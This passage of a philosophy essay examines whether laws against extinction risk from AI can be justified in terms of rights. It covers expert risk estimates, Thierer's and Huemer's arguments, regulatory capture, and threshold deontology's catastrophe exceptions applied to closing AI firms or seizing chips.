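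The estimates show that many informed people don't think the risk is negligible. To lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a law has to remove a hundredth of it if the risk is 10 per cent, about a quarter if it is 0.38 per cent, and about five sixths if it is 0.12 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is low therefore has reason to doubt the worked example even if they think governments are competent.

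But none of these numbers measures how much of the risk a law would remove. The closest evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if things went on as usual, but only five did if practical safety measures were in place. However, a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction, and an expert's belief that a measure will work is weaker evidence than a record of it working.

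*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. They presumably think this would make people safer, but their expertise is in AI, and whether a slowdown would work depends largely on how governments behave.

### Thierer's objections to global control

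Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that a global regulator for AI is unwise and unlikely to work. He says bans and pauses are futile because many countries will never give up a technology that their adversaries are developing. If he is right, a ban restricts people in the countries that obey it without reducing the danger.

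Thierer also thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, because computing power and data are easy to get and have countless harmless uses, while uranium and centrifuges are rare and have few uses. The world's stock of nuclear weapons has fallen from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. He points out that nobody can tell how much treaties contributed, because nuclear weapons are also extremely expensive, unlike code, which costs almost nothing to copy.

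This argument is convincing for small systems but less so for the largest ones. Thierer notes that people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. But New York's law covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a home computer doing a hundred trillion operations a second would need about 30,000 years to do that many. Developers of such models need large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can find.

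Thierer's point about other countries is harder to answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes the kind of global control he rejects, says that a halt needs "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". So Thierer and the proposal's supporters largely agree about how much cooperation a halt would take, but disagree about whether governments could achieve it. A law in one country might still be worth having if it delayed the danger and people used the time to make AI safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose proposals Thierer discusses, wants governments to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones for much the same reason, though he admits that this is difficult.

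Thierer's more serious objection is that regulation could create other existential risks, perhaps bigger ones. It might deprive people of technologies that would protect them from other dangers, or make countries hostile to one another. A treaty that lets states bomb a data centre as a last resort could start a war. Thierer prefers to let people develop new technology freely and learn from their mistakes. Bostrom replies that trial and error can't work for extinction. This seems right, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, but it doesn't remove the danger of a war over enforcement.

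Thierer accepts that governments may need to be more cautious about some uses of AI, such as automated policing with facial recognition, and that some precaution may be needed against autonomous weapons. For AI in general he recommends constant communication between countries and "soft law", meaning informal rules and professional norms. These measures restrict almost nobody, so they are unlikely to add many violations. But if he is right to be pessimistic about treaties, his own proposal probably wouldn't prevent many deaths either, because a country that would refuse to give up an advantage under a binding treaty has even less reason to give it up for an informal norm.

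### Freedom and technology in Huemer's argument

Huemer is a libertarian, and he presents *The Case for Tyranny* as an argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

(1) As technology improves, people can achieve larger effects at lower cost.

(2) Almost any technology that can do a great deal of good can also do a great deal of harm.

(3) So one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply and easily.

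(4) Among eight billion people, at least one will want to.

(5) So humanity will not survive for long after that unless something stops such people.

Huemer considers three remedies. Governments could control only the most dangerous technologies, but they may not be able to anticipate them all. People could build defences, but destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. During the cold war, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. The remaining option is to monitor everyone at all times, "especially" government officials. Huemer asks readers for a better idea.

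One reader suggested monitoring the dangerous machines instead of the people. Huemer thought people would find a way to disable the monitors. A second reader doubted that tyranny would delay the end of the world for long, if at all. A third pointed out that Huemer had argued elsewhere that defence is cheaper than attack, a claim he needed to show that armies would gradually disappear without governments.

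Another reader objected that the loss of freedom would make future lives worse. If tyranny halved the value of every life, saving 100 trillion future people would bring only half the benefit. This matters to Huemer's argument, which relies on the value of future lives. The bigger problem for a state that counts the rights of people alive now is that it would have to watch all 8.2 billion of them. The reduction in risk would have to be large enough to make up for that surveillance.

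The argument applies less well to AI than it first seems to. It concerns people who want to destroy humanity, and the developers in question do not. They are also, at present, companies with enormous data centres, so a state can use the first remedy and restrict a few firms without watching everyone. If Huemer is right that technology gets cheaper, this will eventually change, which gives people who fear surveillance a reason to support narrower controls now. But unless those controls gave somebody enough time to make the technology safe, they would only postpone the surveillance.

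### The state as a violator

Huemer notes that, until now, only governments have been able to deliberately kill more than a few thousand people. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, and no private criminal has come close. A state that aims to minimise rights violations therefore has to count the ones that it and its successors might commit with the powers a new law gives them.

One of Huemer's readers argued that the state is therefore an existential risk itself. Huemer agrees that governments create such risks but denies that they create more than individuals would. He thinks humanity would be gone within a year if every individual could destroy it, but would last far longer if only the largest governments could, because nearly everyone wants to survive and a large group is unlikely to choose to die.

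This is a good reply about weapons that someone has to decide to use, but it is much less reassuring about a system that might kill everyone by accident. The officials running a government laboratory want to live, but so do the owners of the ten firms. A law that closed the firms and moved their work to a ministry might leave the risk about the same while giving the ministry a great deal of power. The risk could even rise if the ministry were worse than the firms at making its systems safe.

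Regulators can also come to serve the industry they are supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. They depend on large companies for technical knowledge, and some may hope to work for those companies later. Suppose the dangerous firm has the best lobbyists and persuades officials to exempt it from the general ban. The state then closes nine harmless firms without preventing extinction. This is a stronger objection to licences that officials grant at their discretion than to a rule that covers every firm without exceptions, though lobbyists can try to change that rule too.

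More powerful AI could also make tyranny easier. The institute's experts in 2026 gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Some said it would improve tools for surveillance and repression. The experts in the 2025 study thought that the centralisation of power would still have a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe even with safety measures in place. Opponents of regulation can cite this as evidence that governments are dangerous, but many regulations would slow rapid AI progress, and power can concentrate in companies as well as in states.

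Suppose, for illustration, that a tyranny would murder 100 million people. If a law saves 8.2 million people in expectation by reducing the risk of extinction, it would have to raise the chance of such a tyranny by 8.2 percentage points before the extra murders cancelled the benefit. A duty to report safety incidents seems very unlikely to raise it that much. A world authority that could inspect every large computer and call on armies to enforce its orders might, especially if nobody could vote it out. If its tyranny could also end in extinction, a much smaller increase would cancel the benefit.

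## Whether regulation needs a catastrophe exception

Suppose everyone agrees that a law would prevent far more rights violations than it commits. Someone who wants to minimise violations needs no further argument for passing it, but a believer in side constraints may still object that it infringes the rights of people who threaten no one. One reply is a *catastrophe exception*, which lets the state override rights when respecting them would lead to disaster. Extinction would qualify, but most of the case for regulating AI to prevent it doesn't depend on such an exception.

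### When an exception makes a difference

A state can use an exception only against someone who still has a right that the measure infringes. If nobody has a right to impose a risk of extinction on other people, an order to the one dangerous firm overrides nothing and needs no exception. (On the culpability account, it might still need one if the developer is blameless.)

Someone who aims to minimise rights violations doesn't need a catastrophe exception either, because his view already lets any right be overridden when that lowers the weighted total of violations.

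So the catastrophe exception matters to people who accept side constraints and want to burden someone who has done nothing to lose their rights. Under the general ban, this means the firm that knows its system is safe but can't convince the inspectors, not the reckless firms. The engineer and the film studio that would lose its chips under the draft treaty are in the same position.

In a footnote, Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Philosophers often describe him as an absolutist, but in *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number*, Kiesewetter (2023) says there are reasons to doubt that he was one.

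### How a threshold works

The best-known kind of exception is *threshold deontology*, on which side constraints hold until the harm of respecting them passes some level. The legal philosopher Michael Moore adopted this view in a 1989 article on torture. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) explains that, on this view, you may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate, but you may, and perhaps must, do so to save enough people. The exception applies more readily to preventing horrors than to making people very well off, so a developer couldn't easily use it to justify endangering everyone to make the world richer.

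In the simplest version, every constraint has the same threshold. If *A* is the harm that breaking a constraint would avert and *T* is the threshold, you may break it only if

*A* > *T*.

A threshold high enough for killing is much too high for small wrongs. Kiesewetter quotes Joel Feinberg's case of a backpacker who is caught in a blizzard, smashes the window of a locked cabin, and shelters there for three days. If *T* is a thousand deaths, he was wrong to break in, even to avoid freezing to death.

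The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sliding scale as the alternative. The threshold rises with the wrong, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose using mathematical functions to decide when an act or a rule may infringe a constraint. They want to add constraints to the economic analysis of law without losing its precision. A simple function with a sliding threshold is

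*A* > *b* + *m* × *D*,

where *D* is the harm done, *b* is a base amount and *m* is a multiple. The base amount stops people from breaking constraints for trivial gains, and the multiple makes graver wrongs harder to justify.

Using the earlier weights (100 for a killing, 50 for punishing an innocent person, 1 for stopping someone's work), suppose that *b* and *m* are both 50 (an invented figure). If breaking the cabin window has a weight of 0.1, the backpacker must avert a harm of more than 50 + 50 × 0.1 = 55. His own death counts for 100, so he may break in. Killing an innocent person must avert a harm of more than 50 + 50 × 100 = 5,050, which means saving at least 51 lives. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) quotes a similar suggestion from Thomas Nagel, that preventing the deaths of fifty innocent people might be enough.

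The general ban burdens 900 employees of the harmless firms, so it requires more than 45,050, or 451 lives. Jailing the engineer requires only 2,550, or 26 lives. It is odd that a state would need a much better reason to close nine firms than to jail a man it knows to be innocent. The formula gives this result because it adds up many small burdens. A defender of thresholds can avoid it by using a larger multiple for punishing the innocent. Cook thinks we have to ask how serious a constraint is before we can say what would override it, so different multiples for different constraints would be natural.

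### Whether every threshold is arbitrary

Alexander doubts that Moore can give any good reason for putting the threshold in one place rather than another. He asks whether the threshold for killing is 2 lives, 20, 200 or 2,000, and why. Without an answer, the threshold looks like something Moore added to save his theory from embarrassing cases.

Anthony Ellis makes the problem more precise in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992). Hijackers hold 400 people on a plane and will blow it up unless you murder someone. Murdering one person to save one is wrong. If murdering one to save 400 is right, there must be a number in between at which the murder becomes right. According to Cook, Ellis argues that nothing could determine that number. A constraint is supposed to make murder wrong in itself, whatever its results, so there is no common scale for comparing that wrongness with the results of refusing.

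Moore compares a constraint to a dam, an analogy he credits to Joseph Raz. Water can rise a long way behind a dam before any spills over. He thinks the threshold for torture is so high that almost no decision a real interrogator faces would reach it. He answers Alexander in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, a chapter in a 2018 volume that Heidi Hurd edited. He argues that constraints already compete with consequences in everyday cases, and that the more stringent obligation takes precedence. On his view, if you may not kill one person to save two, it is because the duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save two people. The duty to save a million people is more stringent than the duty not to kill one, so it takes precedence for the same reason.

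This seems a good answer to the charge that thresholds are foreign to the theory. But if the constraint always prevailed because it was weightier, it is less clear how it differs from a very heavy weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the sliding version can perhaps be shown to give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own actions, and Nozick had called a similar device gimmicky.

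Some defenders of moderate constraints deny that they need an exact threshold. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, compares the problem to asking which grain of sand turns a pile into a heap. Heaps exist even if no single grain makes the difference. Cook prefers a range. When between 50 and 100 lives are at stake, for example, it might be permissible either to commit the murder or to refuse, and refusing would be wrong only above 100. He would find the range's limits by asking what people generally think.

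A legislature could do much the same. New York sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, and people can accept that threshold without believing that the fifty-first casualty has special moral importance. Still, an arbitrary line is easier to accept in a rule about filing reports than in a rule about when the state may imprison innocent people.

Alexander noticed another problem near the threshold. Suppose you may kill an innocent man to save 1,000 people, but only 999 are in danger. It seems you could put one more person in danger and then kill the man to save them all.

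None of this matters much if the state knows that everyone is about to die. Eight billion deaths are far above any threshold these philosophers suggest, and nobody is left to pull into danger. But this reply isn't open to someone who answered the paradox of deontology by denying that harms to different people add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Nozick may be inconsistent here, since he also acknowledges that there are moral catastrophes.

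### When the disaster is only probable

Where the threshold lies matters again when officials are unsure whether a disaster will happen. A threshold of a thousand deaths could mean a thousand deaths that are certain unless the state acts, or a thousand expected deaths. Or the state could require the disaster to have some minimum probability, say 5 per cent.

In the first version of the general ban, officials know that one of the ten firms will kill everyone, so the ban passes all of these tests. The table shows what happens if officials aren't sure that any of the firms is deadly, assuming the ban would remove the whole danger.

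| Chance that one of the firms will kill everyone | More than 1,000 certain deaths | More than 1,000 expected deaths | At least a 5% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Permitted | Permitted (8.2 billion) | Permitted |
| 10% | Forbidden | Permitted (820 million) | Permitted |
| 1% | Forbidden | Permitted (82 million) | Forbidden |
| 1 in a million | Forbidden | Permitted (8,200) | Forbidden |

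A catastrophe exception that applied only when deaths were certain would be useless. The state would have to wait even if the chance of extinction were 99 per cent, and extinction might become certain only when the system had started to kill people.

Counting expected deaths has the opposite fault. The ban passes as long as the chance that it saves everyone is greater than

1,000 ÷ 8.2 billion = 1 in 8.2 million.

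With the sliding threshold of 451 lives, a 1 in 18 million chance of extinction is enough to override the constraint. A constraint that can be overridden this easily hardly protects anyone. Raising the threshold to a million deaths would require a chance of 1 in 8,200, and raising it to 82 million would require 1 per cent. These thresholds lead to quite different policies, and it is hard to see what would justify choosing one over the others.

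Deontologists may also have a reason not to multiply deaths by probabilities at all. Tenenbaum argues in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* that someone who can't know that an act is in her power has different actions available than she would if she were certain, not just a discounted version of the same choice. A minister who closes the firms for a 1 in 8.2 million chance of preventing extinction saves a thousand people in expectation, but he will almost certainly save nobody. Even if he may break a constraint to save a thousand people he knows to be in danger, it doesn't follow that he may break it for a tiny chance of saving everyone.

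A minimum probability fits better with what Nagel says about exceptions. In a passage that Cook quotes, Nagel would keep to absolute restrictions unless the case for breaking them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". If he means this strictly, he would presumably forbid the ban at a probability of 10 per cent. A minimum of 5 per cent is more lenient, but officials would still have to decide whose estimate to use. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, one group's estimate was above 5 per cent and the other's was below it.

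The result also depends on the period. A danger of 1 per cent a year never reaches 5 per cent in any single year, but over ten years it comes to

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

A government that asked the question afresh every January would never act.

It also matters whether the minimum probability applies to the disaster or to the law's reduction of the risk. Suppose a law would cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. The risk of disaster meets a 5 per cent minimum, but the law has only a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing the disaster. The reduction seems to be the right thing to measure, but then a 5 per cent minimum would rule out most laws a government could realistically pass.

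A more sensible rule would raise the minimum probability for more serious wrongs. A 0.1 per cent chance of saving everyone might justify taking a film studio's chips for a month and compensating it for the delay, but it seems a much worse reason to jail someone who has done nothing wrong. This rule would keep a very small chance from justifying a very serious wrong, though the minimum would still be arbitrary.

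Officials may also be sure that there is a danger but unsure who poses it. Suppose one of ten firms will kill everyone, and officials cannot tell which. If the state closes all ten, it is certain to close nine harmless firms, although each firm has a 10 per cent chance of being the deadly one. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer Jackson and Smith's problem about the two skiers by treating each person separately, because constraints protect individuals and not groups. If the same is true of the ten firms, none of them can object that the state is sure to close a harmless firm. Each can object only that it is probably harmless itself. The state can reply that the firm has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and this reply fails only against a firm that knows its own system is safe.

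### An exception or a narrower right

A state that closes a safe firm could say that it overrode the firm's right to run its system, or that the right never covered systems that inspectors can't tell from deadly ones. The first description treats the right as what Brink calls *contributory*, meaning that it counts heavily in deciding what to do but can lose to something weightier. The second treats it as *resultant*, meaning that it is the conclusion left after everything has been weighed, so nothing can override it. Brink thinks people use both ideas, often without noticing. The state closes the firm either way, but the choice between the two descriptions affects what happens next.

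One difference is what the state owes the firm afterwards. As with the starving man and the pie, a duty to apologise and pay is easier to explain if the firm had a right that the state overrode. Brink makes this point with a version of the cabin case, in which a hunter accidentally shoots himself and his companion breaks into the cabin to phone for help. Similarly, Kiesewetter says that someone who breaks a promise for a good reason should still regret not doing what he owed, in a way that an onlooker need not, and has a special responsibility to help with any harm this caused.

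So a state that overrides the safe firm's right should admit it publicly, pay for the firm's losses and let it reopen as soon as possible. It owes the deadly firm none of this. But payment alone doesn't show that the state overrode a right, because a government may have other reasons to compensate people for a prohibition, as Nozick thought it did.

Brink also treats a contributory right as presumptively decisive, so the burden of proof shifts to anyone who wants to override it. American constitutional law often works this way. Under strict scrutiny, a law that restricts a fundamental right must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law that restricts no such right usually needs only a legitimate aim and a reasonable way of pursuing it.

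If the firm's right doesn't cover systems that look dangerous, the firm can't begin its defence by citing the right, because whether it has that right is in dispute. John Oberdiek, whom Brink quotes, holds that "people argue toward rights, not from them". If the right does cover them, officials have to show that the danger is real and that an inspection wouldn't be enough. That is a good reason to prefer the language of exceptions for harmless firms, because a government can close a firm much more easily than a firm can prove that its system is safe.

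A narrower right would also be very hard to state. Brink points out that a right with all its limits written in would have too much fine print to be of much use in politics or education. A right to run computers, for instance, would need a clause for every way inspectors might be unable to recognise a safe system.

The two accounts also differ in when regulators may act and whose rights they may override. If the firm has no right to run its system, stopping it infringes no right, whether the system would kill everyone or only one person. A catastrophe exception applies only when the harm would exceed a threshold, and it ends once inspectors can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. But when the disaster would be large enough, the exception allows regulators to override anybody's rights, while a limit on the right to run dangerous systems affects only the people who run them.

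Only some reasons should count towards the threshold. Kiesewetter argues that a right defeats some reasons without having to outweigh them. If Alan has promised to help Belma move house, he shouldn't even weigh the promise against an invitation to the theatre. Learning that there will be a second play afterwards makes no difference. In the same way, if the deaths a ban would prevent aren't quite enough to justify it, a minister shouldn't add export earnings to make up the difference.

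### Abuse and the scapegoat

Governments can misuse even an exception with demanding conditions. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), which Brink discusses, the Supreme Court said that restrictions on a racial group required "pressing public necessity", but a majority decided that the internment of Japanese Americans met this standard. The government had claimed that it couldn't quickly separate disloyal people from loyal ones, an argument uncomfortably close to the one for the general ban. Closing a company is very different from interning families because of their race, but the case shows how little a strict test may achieve when officials are frightened and judges defer to them.

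An exception can also become routine. People use the idea of "dirty hands" to defend leaders who do something wrong because they have no better choice. In *Drones and Dirty Hands*, Jones and Parrish argue that this idea applies to an emergency that forces someone to break a moral rule, not to a policy of routinely breaking it, such as American drone strikes. An order closing ten firms for a month while inspectors look for the deadly one could count as a response to an emergency. A treaty that takes chips from harmless owners for decades looks more like a policy. Its supporters may reply that the danger will last for decades too, but then the state would be overriding people's rights routinely.

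The most serious objection is that the exception would allow the state to jail the engineer. Cook describes a similar case of Saul Smilansky's, in which terrorists will destroy a major city unless the state punishes an innocent person. Smilansky accepts that punishing the innocent person might be the right decision. But he thinks a deontologist, "qua deontologist, must oppose such a plan", and that anyone who approves of it holds a mixture of moral views.

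Steiker argues in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* that accepting threshold deontology doesn't commit anyone to the death penalty, even if executions deter murder. The estimate of 18 murders prevented per execution supports her position, because it is well below Nagel's figure of fifty. But about eight billion lives are at stake in the engineer's case, so the multiple in the formula would have to be about 16 billion to protect him, and it would be simpler to call the constraint absolute.

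Some philosophers say that we must not commit an injustice even to prevent a catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kant's remark "Better the whole people should perish" than that injustice be done, and calls it hyperbole. But in the scapegoat case, refusing to commit the injustice would literally mean that the whole people perish.

Bernard Williams thought that such horrors are beyond morality and that people in them just act. This view is of little use to a parliament, which must decide beforehand what its officials may do.

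One could also say that jailing the engineer is wrong but that the minister deserves praise for doing it. A state might then keep a law with no exceptions, and expect a minister who breaks it in a real disaster to stand trial. The threat of prison would at least discourage him from inventing disasters. The encyclopedia objects that this view gives him poor guidance, because he can't tell whether to avoid the wrong or earn the praise. He might also reasonably expect a jury of people he had just saved to acquit him.

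### Burdens on harmless people

The main reason to keep an exception is that burdens on people who threaten no one can't be justified as defensive force. Suppose a state can prevent extinction only by taking every large collection of chips for a month, including the film studio's. The studio is not reckless, and its owners haven't consented. If its right to its chips is absolute, the state must leave them alone and let everyone die. Hardly anyone will accept that, and the studio's owners have as much reason as anyone to reject it.

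Without an exception, officials also have a temptation to abuse the idea of self-defence, because if they may restrict only people who are threats, they have a reason to call everybody a threat. They might call the film studio reckless merely because it owns powerful computers. With an exception, they can admit that the studio has done nothing wrong and that they therefore owe it compensation and an end to the restriction. This might prevent some of the abuse that critics of exceptions fear, if a court can hold officials to the exception's terms.

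A narrower exception could allow this without allowing the scapegoat. The state could burden harmless people to avert a disaster, but never use them as the means of averting it. The test is again whether the plan would work without the person who suffers from it. Taking the studio's chips passes, because there would be fewer chips to worry about if the studio had never opened. Jailing the engineer fails, and so does the weekly lottery. A formula based only on the amount of harm doesn't capture this distinction, so anyone who wants it has to add it as a separate, absolute constraint.

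She then has to accept that the state should let everyone die if jailing one innocent person is the only way to save them. This counts heavily against her view, and a defender of ordinary thresholds can fairly say that it is still fanatical, only in fewer cases. But neither New York's law nor the draft treaty depends on punishing anyone the state knows to be innocent. A legislature could adopt the narrower exception for harmless firms and chip owners even if its members still disagreed about the engineer.
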